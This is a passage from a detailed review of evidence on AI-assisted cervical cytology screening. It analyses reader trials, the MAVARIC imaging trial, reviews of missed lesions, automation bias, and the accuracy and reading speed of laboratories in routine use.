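| Concurrent (AI from the start) | 83.5% | 83.3% | 53 seconds |
| Triage (AI chooses the slides to read) | 82.9% | 94.8% | 130 seconds |

The table treats the published gains, such as 20.2% for sensitivity in second reading, as percentage points. Xue does not specify whether they are points or relative gains, but points are more likely because the 2026 trial also uses a percent sign for a gain in points. If the gains were relative, second reading would reach a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 82.1%. The gains for the other modes would also be smaller, but the order of the modes would stay the same.

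Second reading takes 35 seconds longer per slide than unaided reading, close to the half minute that the juniors in the 2026 trial needed to read a slide with AI. This makes sense because the reader examines the slide in full before checking what the software found. To see what the extra time achieves, suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 slides, 50 of them abnormal, with the accuracy in the table.

| Compared with unaided reading | Extra abnormal slides found | False alarms avoided | Reading time |
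|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 10 | 125 | 10 hours more |
| Concurrent | 9 | 103 | 41 hours less |
| Triage | 8 | 212 | 19 hours less |

Moving from concurrent to second reading would find one or two more abnormal slides and spare about 23 women a false alarm, but it would take 51 more hours of a cytologist's time. Most laboratories would reject that tradeoff, since they could use the same hours to recheck negative slides or read more women's samples. These estimates treat median times as averages, and the 2.9-point difference in sensitivity might not recur with other readers.

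The small advantage of second reading is still to be expected, because a reader who has searched the whole slide herself can find cells that the software failed to show. A reader who spends 53 seconds on a slide has time for little beyond the displayed cells, so she is likely to miss any abnormal cells the software leaves out.

Second reading also changed far more answers here than in X-ray reading, where Fogliato's radiologists revised only about 5 percent of the answers that differed from the AI's. The cytologists missed 33.8 percent of the abnormal slides unaided. If they missed as many on the first pass of a second reading, they must have corrected at least 60 percent of those misses after seeing the software's output, or at least 40 percent if the reported gains are relative rather than in percentage points. This may be because the software gave them new evidence. A radiologist who has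 studied an X-ray and then sees a flag is looking at the same shadow again, whereas a cytologist may be seeing the abnormal cell for the first time.

Triage had by far the highest specificity, probably because, as in the 2023 study, slides that the software removes cannot produce false alarms. If readers had wrongly flagged the remaining normal slides as often as they did in concurrent reading, the software would have had to remove about 69 percent of all normal slides to reach a specificity of 94.8 percent. Triage also limits sensitivity, because readers cannot catch abnormal slides that the software has removed.

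More than 90 percent of the cytologists agreed that AI made them more confident in their diagnoses. They preferred concurrent reading, the quickest mode, although triage scored highest in the questionnaire. Rosbach's pathologists also felt more confident after following advice, so such confidence is weak evidence that a reading mode is safe.

### A hospital where readers beat the software

The main counterexample is older. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer*, tested a system called AICCS at a hospital in Guangzhou. For 2,780 women, the researchers compared the software alone, cytologists reading digital slides without help, and cytologists who saw the software's boxes around suspicious cells. About 4 percent of the slides were abnormal, as in ordinary screening. The published percentages translate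 into these counts:

| | Abnormal slides found, of 111 | False alarms, of 2,669 normal slides |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 105 | about 294 |
| Cytologists alone | 101 | about 35 |
| Cytologists with AI | 110 | about 11 |

The cytologists and the software did better together than either did alone. With AI, the cytologists missed one abnormal slide, so they rescued at least five of the software's six misses and overrode at most one of its 105 hits. They also removed at least 96 percent of its false alarms. At the software's sensitivity of 94.6 percent, corrections raise sensitivity only if the rescue rate is more than 17.5 times the override rate, and these readers were well above that ratio.

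Experience may explain some of the difference from the two studies of juniors, since these cytologists wrongly flagged only 1.3 percent of normal slides without help. But cytologists often disagree about borderline slides, as the teams in the Genius trial did. These readers agreed with the reference on all but a dozen of 2,780 slides, which is suspiciously good and suggests that their readings were not independent of it. Six cytologists at the hospital labelled the slides for the project, with an expert to settle disputes. Wang and colleagues do not state whether the readers came from the same group, and they do not describe the order of the readings or any break between them. A reader who remembered a slide, or who shared the habits of the people who had labelled it, would score higher for reasons unrelated to AI.

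Wang and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in 2020, and they highlight a gain in sensitivity of 13.3 percentage points in their summary. They assigned each of 608 women's slides to the software, to cytologists or to cytologists with AI. The confidence intervals show that the three arms contained 16, 15 and 15 abnormal slides respectively. The cytologists found 13 of their 15 and the cytologists with AI found all 15, so the gain amounts to two slides. Only nine slides across the trial were ASC-H or worse, one of them in the software's arm. The trial matters as an early attempt to randomise, but it had too few abnormal slides to settle anything about sensitivity.

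### Twenty images per slide

Atypical gland cells are a harder test of having the reader see only what the software selects. They appear in 0.15 to 1 percent of Pap tests but can indicate cancer of the cervix or the womb lining. Software also has few examples to learn from. *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* reports that the AICyte classifier had 4,312 images of such cells among its 534,000 training images.

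One study of AICyte used 185 slides diagnosed with atypical glandular cells, 50 with HSIL, 50 with LSIL and 200 negative slides. A pathologist with 20 years' experience read all 485 under the microscope and, a month later, read them again from the 20 images that AICyte selected for each slide. Two colleagues read only the images. The first pathologist averaged 137 seconds per slide with the microscope and 44 with the images, and the other two averaged 43 and 40 seconds.

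The consensus of the three matched the original laboratory diagnosis on 461 slides, or 95.1 percent. More importantly, biopsy found CIN2+ or a glandular cancer or its precursor in 111 of the women, and the consensus called every one of them either HSIL or atypical gland cells. With no misses in 111, the true miss rate could still be about 3 percent, but the 20 images evidently contained enough to flag these cases. The consensus also raised specificity for these lesions from 41.2 to 49.0 percent, which is 12 fewer false positives among the 153 women without them.

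The original diagnoses also had a sensitivity of 100 percent, because the researchers chose their abnormal slides from those the laboratory had already reported as abnormal, and none of the 13 biopsied women whose original diagnosis was negative had a lesion. The study could therefore show whether readers using the images miss lesions that were found under the microscope, but not whether they find additional ones.

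The consensus also obscures differences between readers. The three pathologists called 201, 212 and 238 slides negative, and the consensus called 211 negative. The third pathologist must therefore have called at least 27 slides negative that the other two considered abnormal. In a laboratory where only one person reads each slide, those would have been reported as negative. The totals don't show how serious the abnormalities were.

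### Weak points in the designs

Nearly all these studies measure accuracy against the opinion of senior cytologists. The software learned from labels by similar experts, so readers who change their answers to match the software also tend to agree more with the reference. The measured gain of Baltay's students fell by about half when another panel supplied the labels. Biopsies would provide a reference that doesn't depend on cytologists' opinions. Wang and colleagues used biopsies to compare the software with cytologists and found no significant difference, but they did not report the same comparison for cytologists with AI. According to ReachMD, the 2026 trial's researchers name the lack of biopsy confirmation as a limitation and propose follow-up to obtain it.

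Except for Wang's 2,780 slides, the trials also used a higher share of abnormal slides than a working laboratory sees. About 15 percent were abnormal in the 2026 trial, nearly 60 percent in the glandular study and nearly half in the Genius trial that Hologic submitted to the FDA. The Genius trial enrolled roughly 225 slides in each of four abnormal categories. Judging by the experiments on rare targets, the higher share probably raises the sensitivity of both unaided and aided reading and makes rescues easier.

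The 2026 trial compares a microscope without AI to a screen with AI, so it changes two things at once. *Cytology Screening Using Z‐Stack Digital Slides* (Tanaka and Fukuoka, 2025) tested the screen by itself. Four cytologists read 91 samples on glass and as digital slides that they could focus through. They took two to five minutes longer on the screen, and the researchers conclude that the two methods are not completely equivalent. So the 144 seconds that the 2026 readers saved per slide came from looking at far fewer cells, not from the screen. The screen may have slightly hindered the AI group, in which case the trial understates the gain in accuracy. A third group that read on the screen without AI, which Wang's comparison included, would have separated the effect of the AI from that of the screen.

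The order of the readings is a further problem in the Genius trial. Twelve teams read their site's share of 1,994 slides first by microscope, then with the older ThinPrep imager and finally with Genius, with at least 14 days between rounds. The researchers shuffled the slides before each round, but every team used the three methods in the same order. Each team had therefore seen every slide twice before using the AI, so any effect of memory or practice would have favoured Genius. The crossover trials avoid this problem by varying the order of the methods.

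Four readers are too few to represent junior cytologists in general. The confidence intervals in the 2026 trial are only as wide as sampling of slides alone would make them, so they indicate how these four readers would do on other slides, not how another four would do. The total also doesn't show whether one reader relied heavily on the AI while another ignored it. The four-mode study, with 108 readers, is much stronger in this respect. The readers in the 2026 trial also knew when they had AI and that researchers were watching, which the researchers accept may have made them more attentive.

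Companies took part in most of this research. Two contributors to the 2023 study by Xue and colleagues worked at the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Staff of Cells Vision, whose website hosts AICCS, co-wrote Wang's study, and staff of Ruiqian Technologies, which makes AICyte, co-wrote the glandular study. Developers choose the slides, the cutoff and the comparison, and each choice can make the software look better, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. Stanek-Widera and colleagues caution that many studies of AI in cervical screening use old slides from one centre and have little outside validation.

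### What the totals leave out

None of these trials reports how individual answers changed, only totals for each way of reading. In the 2026 trial, the readers missed about 80 abnormal slides with the microscope and 40 with AI. In the best case, AI helped them find 40 of the 80, and they missed none that they had recognised with the microscope. In the worst case, they found all 80 but missed 40 others that they had recognised with the microscope, which would be a negative consultation on one in five of the slides they had got right alone. Both cases give the same sensitivity, specificity and reading time.

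The totals also don't reflect changes of grade. A slide counts as a hit whether the reader calls it ASC-US or HSIL, although ASC-US may lead to an HPV test and HSIL to a colposcopy. A reader who downgraded ten of the software's HSIL slides to ASC-US would have the same sensitivity at the usual threshold.

The crossover trials have almost everything needed to fill this gap. For every slide, the 2026 trial has a reader's answer from the microscope, a reader's answer with AI, a reference diagnosis and presumably the software's own answer. Sorting the slides by these answers would fill in the eight-row table of rescues, overrides and negative consultations. Second reading could fill in the table even more directly if readers recorded their first answer, because their two answers would be minutes apart instead of weeks.

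Even the sorted table would include the ordinary variation between readings that made Rosbach's results hard to interpret. In the glandular study, the pathologist with 20 years' experience put 82 of the 485 slides in a different category when reading the images a month after reading the slides under the microscope. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of those changes came from the switch to 20 images.

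## Screening trials and reviews of missed lesions

The totals from the reader trials don't show whether cytologists missed a lesion because they never saw the abnormal cells or because they saw them and judged them harmless. An English trial from before deep learning does, because its researchers re-examined the slides that assisted readers had missed to see what the machine had displayed. That trial had about twenty times as many samples as the largest reader trial and used biopsy as its endpoint, so it is still the best evidence on why assisted readers miss lesions.

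### Twenty-two fields or ten

Cytyc, which Hologic later bought, made the ThinPrep Imaging System. According to Cytyc's description to the FDA, an image processor scans the stained slide, looks for cells with suspicious features, especially dark nuclei, and stores the coordinates of 22 fields of view. The cytologist then views the same glass slide on a motorised microscope, pressing a key to move from one field to the next. If she finds nothing abnormal in the 22 fields, she reports the slide as negative without seeing the rest of it. If she marks any field, the microscope takes her across the whole cell spot before she makes a diagnosis. Hologic (2023) describes the same routine for a newer model, the Integrated Imager.

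Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint system shows 10 fields and follows the same rule. It can also mark up to a quarter of slides as needing no further review.

Neither system labels cells, so a reader cannot adopt a wrong diagnosis from them. The 22 fields come up on every slide, even a normal one, so a cell's presence in a field means only that it lay in one of the more suspicious areas of that slide.

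Cytyc's own approval study covered 9,550 slides from four American laboratories. With the imager, cytologists found 82.0 percent of the slides that an expert panel called ASC-US or worse, compared with 75.6 percent by ordinary microscopy. For HSIL or worse, the gain was about six points and could be due to chance. The cytologists read the slides manually first and with the imager 48 days later, so any memory of the slides would have favoured the imager. In a smaller test, a cytologist looked only at the 22 fields the imager selected on each of 33 slides containing cancer or its immediate precursor, and found abnormal cells on every slide. With only 33 slides, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9 percent.

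### The MAVARIC trial

For the *MAVARIC* trial, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) collected 73,266 samples in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009 and kept 72,837 for analysis. One laboratory read them all. The researchers first assigned each general practice to one of two kinds of liquid-based preparation, because each imaging system worked with a different one. They then randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading alone and 48,271 to a paired arm, in which staff read each slide both manually and with an imaging system.

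In the paired arm, the assisted reading came first. The cytologist left no ink on the slide, and a coordinator removed the result and returned the slide to the ordinary queue, so the manual reader did not know whether anyone had already read it with a machine. The laboratory also used the imager's darker stain on every ThinPrep slide, because the stain would otherwise have revealed the allocation. Because of the manual-only arm, readers could not assume that a slide had already been read, and the trial could check whether the paired design changed how they worked. It does not seem to have done so, since manual readers reported about 5.5 percent of routine slides as abnormal in both arms.

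Both readings then went through the laboratory's normal steps. If the first reader passed a slide as negative, a second person skimmed the whole slide, which takes about 90 seconds. Senior staff checked the abnormal slides. Each woman's follow-up depended on the worse of the two final results. High-grade results, roughly HSIL or worse, led straight to colposcopy. Low-grade results, roughly ASC-US and LSIL, led in most cases to an HPV test, and women who tested positive went to colposcopy.

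A lesion that either method found therefore usually reached a biopsy. A lesion that both missed usually stayed hidden, so the trial can compare the two sensitivities but cannot measure either on its own. The counts for CIN2+ were:

| | Assisted reading positive | Assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Doctors found the last 16 by other routes, for example because a woman was already in follow-up. The relative sensitivity is

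(577 + 31) / (577 + 83) = 0.92

with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.95. If manual reading finds 79 percent of lesions, an earlier estimate that Kitchener and colleagues adopt, assisted reading finds 6.3 points fewer. They had set a loss of five points as the limit. For CIN3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95.

These figures probably overstate the machines' performance slightly. The machines failed to read 1,721 of the slides in the paired arm, and for those slides the analysis used the manual result for both methods, as a laboratory would have done.

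Specificity rose from 96.8 to 97.3 percent with assistance. Compared with manual reading, assisted reading missed 52 more lesions and gave 260 fewer women without CIN2+ a positive result. Kitchener and colleagues thought the gain in specificity did not justify the missed lesions. By their count, 19 percent of the extra colposcopies that resulted from manual reading found CIN2+, which is about what doctors expect when they refer women with a low-grade result and a positive HPV test.

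Some of the loss in sensitivity could come from assisted readers applying a stricter criterion. Under the normal-distribution model used for the invented laboratory, manual readers, whose sensitivity was 79 percent, would still have found about 77 percent of lesions if they had tightened their criterion to match the assisted specificity. The assisted readers found about 73 percent. By this estimate, about two of the 6.3 points come from a stricter criterion and about four from being less able to tell abnormal slides from normal ones. The split is rough because the HPV test decided many of the results.

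Other trials are less clear. *A three-armed trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System* used 11,416 routine samples and found a sensitivity for high-grade disease of 81.1 percent with the imager and 86.8 percent without. The ratio, 0.93, is nearly the same as in MAVARIC, but it is based on only 14 missed lesions with the imager and 9 without, so the difference could easily be chance. Kitchener and colleagues also describe a Scottish trial that allocated about 110,000 samples to assisted or manual reading. Assisted readers reported high-grade changes on 1.45 percent of slides and manual readers on 1.38 percent, which could also be chance. That trial counted abnormal reports instead of biopsies, and nobody read the same slide both ways. Its result may not conflict with MAVARIC, since the first assisted readings in Manchester also produced about as many high-grade reports as the manual ones.

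### Which lesions the assisted readers missed

The shortfall in Manchester began with the doubtful slides. On first reading, assisted cytologists called 5.3 percent of slides low-grade, compared with 7.5 percent for cytologists reading manually. Assisted cytologists called slightly more slides high-grade, 1.3 percent compared with 1.2 percent, but senior staff later changed 4.6 percent of the assisted high-grade calls to negative and 1.6 percent of the manual ones.

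| Grade given by the method that found the lesion | Found by manual reading only | Found by assisted reading only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 23 |
| High | 29 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 31 |

The biopsies suggest that the extra low-grade calls were meaningful and that the lesions behind them were not found by luck. In 317 HPV-positive women, the manual reader found low-grade changes and the assisted reading was negative. About 15 percent of these women had CIN2+. Among the 125 HPV-positive women whose two readings were reversed, the share was 16 percent. The slides that assisted readers called negative were thus about as serious as other low-grade slides from women with HPV.

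The rule for marking fields may have contributed. A manual reader who is unsure about a few cells screens the rest of the slide anyway. An assisted reader who marks the same cells must then do a full screen, which takes several times longer than the 22 fields did. The trial did not test whether this made readers reluctant to mark doubtful cells, but such reluctance would produce the pattern in the figures. The pattern does not seem to occur everywhere, because Thrall, Russell and colleagues found no such shift in *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System does not alter the frequency of* ASC-US reports.

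### What the machine had displayed

To find out why assisted reading had missed lesions, two pathologists and the laboratory's trial coordinator re-examined the fields the machine had chosen, without knowing either result, and decided each case by majority. They were able to review 61 of the 83 slides. In 46, the fields contained abnormal cells that the cytologist had passed as normal, an interpretation error. In the other 15, the panel saw nothing abnormal in the fields and recorded a location error.

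Six of the 15 location errors were on slides that FocalPoint had marked as needing no further review, so no cytologist had looked at any fields on them. Without those six slides, the displayed fields included the abnormal cells on 46 of 55 slides, or 84 percent. All three location errors on slides that manual readers had called high-grade were among the six, so whenever a cytologist had looked at the fields of a high-grade slide that the panel could review, those fields included the abnormal cells.

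The 22 slides left out could change the proportion of misses that were interpretation errors. Staff had signed 15 of them out of the FocalPoint system by mistake, which made the fields inaccessible, and the other seven had an unreadable barcode or were still outstanding. Interpretation errors would account for 55 percent of the 83 misses if all 22 were location errors, and 82 percent if all 22 were interpretation errors.

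A more serious doubt is that hindsight may have influenced the panel. Its set also included, as a disguise, ten slides on which both methods had been right, but these too came from women with CIN2+. A panel that expects a lesion on every slide will be quick to see one, and without normal slides in the set nobody can tell how often it would have called harmless cells abnormal. Some of the 46 may therefore be slides that most cytologists would reasonably have passed. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical cancer* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023), a Polish audit of negative slides that preceded cervical cancer, used a better design, in which three pathologists reread each slide mixed with two others to disguise it.

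The Manchester panel then went through 39 of the misread slides and tried to work out why the cytologist had gone wrong:

| Likely reason | Slides |
|---|---|
| Few cells in the fields | 9 |
| Abnormal cells at the edge of a field | 7 |
| Dark, crowded clumps of cells | 6 |
| Inflammatory cells | 3 |
| Abnormal cells unusually pale or small | 2 |
| Hard to grade | 2 |
| Blood on the slide | 1 |
| No reason found | 9 |

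Most of these would make a slide difficult for anyone, but the machine created the problem at the edge of the field. A manual reader moves the slide in overlapping views, so a cell at the edge of one view sits nearer the middle of the next. A reader who jumps between 22 separate places loses this overlap. Kitchener and colleagues think she also loses context. Whether a dark clump is worrying depends partly on how the other cells on the slide look, and she has seen only a small fraction of them.

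Of the possible explanations for the misses, monotony has the least support. All five cytologists who answered a survey near the end of the trial strongly agreed that assisted reading was more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading manually. That fits the research on vigilance, but five opinions do not establish that boredom caused any of the misses. Inexperience is a poor explanation, since the disagreements were spread evenly over three years. The cytologists did not improve with practice, likely in part because the protocol kept them from seeing where their two readings had differed. One of them asked for that feedback.

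Of the 582 slides whose final assisted result was high-grade, 21 had been negative on first reading and were caught by the laboratory's own second check, in which another person skimmed the whole slide for 90 seconds. In the manual readings, the same check caught 15 of 617. All 83 missed lesions had also got past this check or past the senior staff who reviewed the slides it flagged.

### Other reviews of missed slides

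A study by Halford and colleagues, cited by Kitchener and colleagues, found proportions similar to those in Manchester. Laboratories made two slides from each woman's sample, a conventional smear for manual reading and a liquid-based slide for the imager. Halford and colleagues reviewed 37 abnormalities that imager readers had missed and found that 31 had been visible in the 22 fields. In most of those 31 cases, only about five of the 22 fields held any abnormal cells.

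Two later studies re-examined old negative Pap slides from women who soon afterwards had a high-grade result. In one, Barroeta, Reilly and colleagues (2012) reviewed the slides of 45 women with a new diagnosis of high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion (HSIL) who had a negative test read with the ThinPrep Imaging System within the previous year. On review, 31 slides were still negative, presumably because the brush had picked up no abnormal cells or the lesion had not yet developed. Nine slides had abnormal cells in the fields the imager had selected, and four had them only elsewhere on the slide.

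The study reports that the imager's sensitivity for any abnormality was 99.95 percent. This figure deserves little weight, because the study counted a miss only if the woman was diagnosed with HSIL within a year. Most of the misses in Manchester would not have been counted under this rule unless someone had happened to test the woman again.

Goyal, Heymann and colleagues (2021) reviewed 57 negative Pap tests from HPV-positive women whose biopsies showed HSIL within six months. Four people first read the slides independently, along with 57 slides from healthy women, which guards against hindsight better than the Manchester review did. After a joint second look, 17 of the 57 were still negative or were unfit to read, four had rare abnormal cells outside the imager's fields, and 36 had been screened or interpreted incorrectly.

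| Review | Missed slides | Abnormal cells in the fields | No abnormal cells in the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchener and colleagues | 61 | 46 | 15 |
| Halford and colleagues | 37 | 31 | 6 |
| Barroeta and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Together these make 122 of 151, or about four in five. The studies chose their slides differently, so the pooled figure is only a rule of thumb. Still, none of the four found that the machine's choice of fields was the main problem.

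*Underrecognized Patterns of High-Grade Squamous Intraepithelial Lesion on ThinPrep Preparations*, by Goyal and colleagues, describes three appearances of high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion (HSIL) that readers repeatedly misread. Two resemble the harmless processes of metaplasia, in which one normal cell type replaces another, and repair after an injury. The third is a small, rare clump of cells without visible borders between them. Choosing better fields would not have helped much with the first two, because a cytologist who mistakes HSIL for metaplasia or repair will do so in any field.

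Rereading every slide is another way to look for misses. Martin, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Does total manual rescreening of negative pap tests ... add any value?*, took 3,340 slides that cytologists had passed based on the 22 fields and had the same cytologist read each one in full. She found 181 abnormal slides (5.4 percent), of which 147 were ASC-US, 19 were LSIL and none was HSIL. Follow-up biopsies found one CIN2. Martin and colleagues conclude that rescreening negative slides is unnecessary.

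The result is reassuring about HSIL, though zero in 3,340 still allows a true rate of about one in 1,100. It is also lower than the Manchester figures would predict. In Manchester, about one in 540 negative assisted readings missed a CIN2+ lesion that manual reading found, which would be about six in 3,340. The gap may be partly because biopsy results were available for only some of the women in Martin's study, and more because the same cytologist did both readings. A cytologist who has misjudged some cells once is likely to misjudge them again, so a second reading by the same person can find cells outside the fields but is poor at finding interpretation errors, which the other reviews suggest are more common.

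### Was it automation bias?

On the 46 slides, the machine had pointed to the right place, but the cytologist decided that nothing was there. These errors do not fit the definitions of automation bias well, because they are closer to wrongly overriding a correct machine than to trusting a wrong one too much. Only the 15 location errors were omission errors.

People also misjudge cells without AI. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites a pooled analysis of 655 slides reported as negative, of which reviewers called 340 abnormal on a second reading. In other studies cited in the same review, the share was between 4.6 and 15 percent, so the figure depends heavily on which slides reviewers choose and how much they know about them. Readers often miss abnormal smears because the abnormal cells are sparse. In one comparison, 34 of 43 missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal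 cells, against 5 of 45 smears that readers had correctly called abnormal.

The 31 lesions that only assisted reading found in the Manchester trial are a measure of how often unaided readers fail. Kitchener and colleagues class all 31 as interpretation errors by the manual reader. They had little choice, since a manual reader has the whole slide available and her misses can't be attributed to a machine that failed to show her part of it. But she probably passed over some of these cells without noticing them.

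Manual readers missed 31 of the 608 lesions that assisted reading found, or 5.1 percent, which gives a rough baseline for ordinary disagreement between two readings of a slide. At that rate, assisted readers would have missed about 34 of the 660 lesions that manual reading found. Depending on what the 22 unreviewed slides contained, they missed between 46 and 68 even though the abnormal cells were displayed to them. So at least half of these interpretation errors look like ordinary human error, leaving 12 to 34 above the baseline, and an excess of 12 could be chance.

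Something about assisted reading probably did make judgement worse, but the trial does not show what. One possible cause is trust in the machine. A cytologist who believes that the imager has already done the hard part may glance at each field and take the absence of anything striking as proof that the slide is normal. But the short viewing time, the cells at the edges, the missing context and the effort of marking a field would also worsen the judgement of a reader who did not trust the machine. To separate trust from these other causes, researchers could give two groups of cytologists the same 22 fields, tell one group that a machine had chosen them and the other that a colleague had, and compare their misses.

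### What carries over to present classifiers

In a modern gallery, software still searches and a person still judges, so the person's judgement remains a weak point however good the search becomes. If detectors have improved since 2006, interpretation errors should now make up an even larger share of the misses. The results for junior readers in the 2026 crossover trial seem to fit this, because these readers probably dismissed at least 17 abnormal slides that the software had flagged.

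Viewing cells as cropped tiles eases some of these difficulties but not others. Software crops each tile around a cell, so abnormal cells no longer end up at the edge of the picture. A tile shows much less of a cell's surroundings than a microscope field does, so the cytologist has less context unless they open the whole slide. Crowded clumps are likely to remain hard to interpret, especially in a flat image. Sparse abnormal cells may become easier to spot because a gallery can show six cells from six different fields together, although it can also hide them among harmless lookalikes.

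The main difference from AI-assisted screening is that the Manchester cytologists judged doubtful cells without a label. *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning* (2021) describes software that gives each slide a score from 0 to 1 and displays its ten most suspicious cells. If a cytologist had seen a score of 0.9 beside a doubtful cell, she might well have called it abnormal, and some of the 46 lesions might have been found. Fogliato's radiologists reported more findings when a flag was on the screen, which suggests that labels can have this effect.

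A label can also mislead. Marzahl's experts left most of the false labels on dividing cells uncorrected, and a low score beside a real HSIL cell could lead a cytologist to dismiss a suspicion she would have acted on in an unlabelled field. MAVARIC provides no evidence about this risk, because its machines never reported a cell as normal. It also doesn't show how readers respond to frequent false alarms. In one test, the 2021 software wrongly flagged 26.3 percent of slides at a cutoff where it missed 0.8 percent, all of them ASC-US. A cytologist who dismisses that many high scores in a week may start to discount even the correct ones.

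Other laboratories can adopt the Manchester review's method more easily than they can apply its numbers. If a laboratory stores exactly which tiles, labels and scores a cytologist saw, it can determine after a missed lesion whether the software failed to show the cells, showed them with a reassuring label, or showed them with a warning that the cytologist dismissed.

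## Routine use: cohorts, reading time and slides no person reads

Laboratories that already use AI process far more slides than any trial, and their staff know that patients depend on the results. But laboratories buy this software to reduce the amount of reading people do, so they seldom have a full second reading to compare the results with. The meaning of their figures therefore depends on which slides someone checked.

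### A programme for 703,000 women

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports on a programme in Hubei province, China, that enrolled 703,103 women in 2017 and 2018. The software is long out of date, but the way the programme checked it is still instructive.

The software classed each slide as normal, abnormal or unsatisfactory, displayed the 20 most suspicious images and gave the slide a score from 0 to 1. This score was a weighted average in which the m-th cell had a weight proportional to e^(−m). If the software ranked the cells from most to least abnormal, as the formula implies, the top cell had 63 percent of the total weight and the top three had 95 percent. A slide with very few abnormal cells could therefore score high.

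Twelve cytologists then gave each abnormal slide a Bethesda grade and skimmed the normal ones. The results that Bao and colleagues call AI-assisted therefore include human judgement, and the paper does not report how often the cytologists changed the software's answer. A panel of five other cytologists, who did not know the first result, read all 34,738 abnormal slides under a microscope, mixed with 63,811 randomly chosen normal slides, about a tenth of the total.

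The panel gave the same grade as the AI-assisted reading on 94.7 percent of these slides. It confirmed 99.1 percent of the normal slides. It called 10.7 percent of the ASC-US slides normal, but none of the slides graded LSIL or worse. Doctors took biopsies from 6,697 women and found 1,088 CIN2+ lesions. With LSIL as the cutoff, AI-assisted reading had flagged 90.1 percent of these lesions and the panel 84.3 percent. Specificity was similar, at 94.8 percent for AI-assisted reading and 95.2 percent for the panel.

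The panel had called 23 of the women with lesions normal, while the AI-assisted reading had called only one normal. Two cytologists later reviewed the 23 slides, and both still called 15 normal. The software had picked out fewer than three suspicious cells on 22 of the slides, which fits the older finding that people miss lesions when abnormal cells are sparse.

### What checking a tenth hides

The panel found 578 abnormal slides in its sample of normal ones. At the same rate, the other 580,000 or so would contain about 5,250 more, of which roughly 590 would be LSIL or ASC-H. The panel never saw these slides. To estimate how many abnormal slides the AI-assisted reading caught in the whole programme, the misses in the sample have to count about ten times:

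| Slides the panel would call | Caught by AI-assisted reading, as counted | Caught, with the sample scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| ASC-US or worse | 98.2% | about 85% |
| LSIL, ASC-H or HSIL | 99.4% | about 94% |

Overall agreement, by contrast, rises from 94.7 to about 98.5 percent because the easy normal slides then count in full. That figure alone would make the programme look safer than the table suggests.

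The comparison of 23 missed lesions with one is uneven for the same reason. The panel's misses could be found on any slide the software had flagged, but those of the AI-assisted reading could be found on only a tenth of the slides it had passed. One lesion in a tenth of the slides suggests about ten in all, but an estimate from a single event is weak, and the true number could be as high as 56. With ten, sensitivity would be about 89 percent for the AI-assisted reading and 84 percent for the panel. With 56, the figures would be 86 and 85 percent.

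The biopsies are a further weakness. Under the protocol, women went to biopsy if either reading was LSIL or worse, but fewer than half of the women with an AI-assisted reading of LSIL or worse are recorded as having had one. Another 2,100 of the biopsied women had an AI-assisted result of ASC-US, although the panel had given a higher grade to only 481 such slides. At least 1,600 women must have had a biopsy for some other reason, which Bao and colleagues do not explain. All the cytologists in both groups also worked for Landing, which supplied the scanner.

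### From 55 seconds to 13

The first benefit laboratories notice is speed. In *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening* (Zhao, 2024), two pathologists reviewed the images that AICyte selected from 32,451 Pap slides. They averaged 55.1 seconds per slide over the first 3,000 cases and 12.9 seconds over the last 6,000. The overall mean was 22.2 seconds, which implies about 20 seconds per slide in between. If the pathologists looked at all 20 images for each slide, they were spending about two-thirds of a second per image by the end.

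Practice must explain some of this. A new user has to learn the viewer and how the software misclassifies harmless cells, and most screening slides are normal. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes a test of Genius on 890 slides in which reading also became faster as staff got used to the system, with times between 37 and 77 seconds. But readers may also look less carefully after rejecting thousands of harmless galleries, which would fit the experiments on rare targets. The pathologists in the study of gland cells took about three times as long per slide with the same system, although more of their slides were abnormal and needed more thought.

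Zhao's accuracy figures cover the whole study, so they don't show how many lesions pathologists missed at the speed of the last 6,000 slides. Pathologists with AICyte had a sensitivity of 97.89 percent for CIN2+, the same as the original laboratory reading, and the software alone reached 99.30 percent at its cutoff for setting slides aside. These percentages are consistent with 142 lesions, of which the pathologists found 139 and the software 141. If so, only about 26 lesions would fall among the last 6,000 slides. Even if the pathologists had found all 26, their true miss rate at that speed could be as high as 11 percent.

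To separate practice from falling scrutiny, a laboratory would have to compare early and late reading on several measures:

| Measure | If readers have become more skilled | If readers look less carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Known abnormal slides slipped into the queue | Found at least as often | Missed more often |
| Time on slides with suspicious images | Stays well above the time on clear ones | Shrinks towards it |
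| Corrections of planted software errors | As frequent as before | Less frequent |
| Early slides read again at the end | Same or better result | Worse result |

The known abnormal slides matter most because a busy laboratory can collect enough of them within weeks, whereas natural misses take years to discover. The known abnormal slides have to be few, or readers will learn to expect them.

The FDA examined whether reading speed affected accuracy in the Genius trial by comparing the 12 cytologists with one another. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per slide. The fastest had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent and a specificity of 93.8 percent, while the slowest had a sensitivity of 98.0 percent and a specificity of 72.6 percent. Across all 12, time explained almost none of the variation in sensitivity and about 18 percent of the variation in specificity, and the agency concluded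 that review time did not appear to affect performance. With 12 people, the comparison could have detected only a strong effect. It also cannot predict how one person's accuracy would change if she read faster, since fast readers may be fast because they are more skilled.

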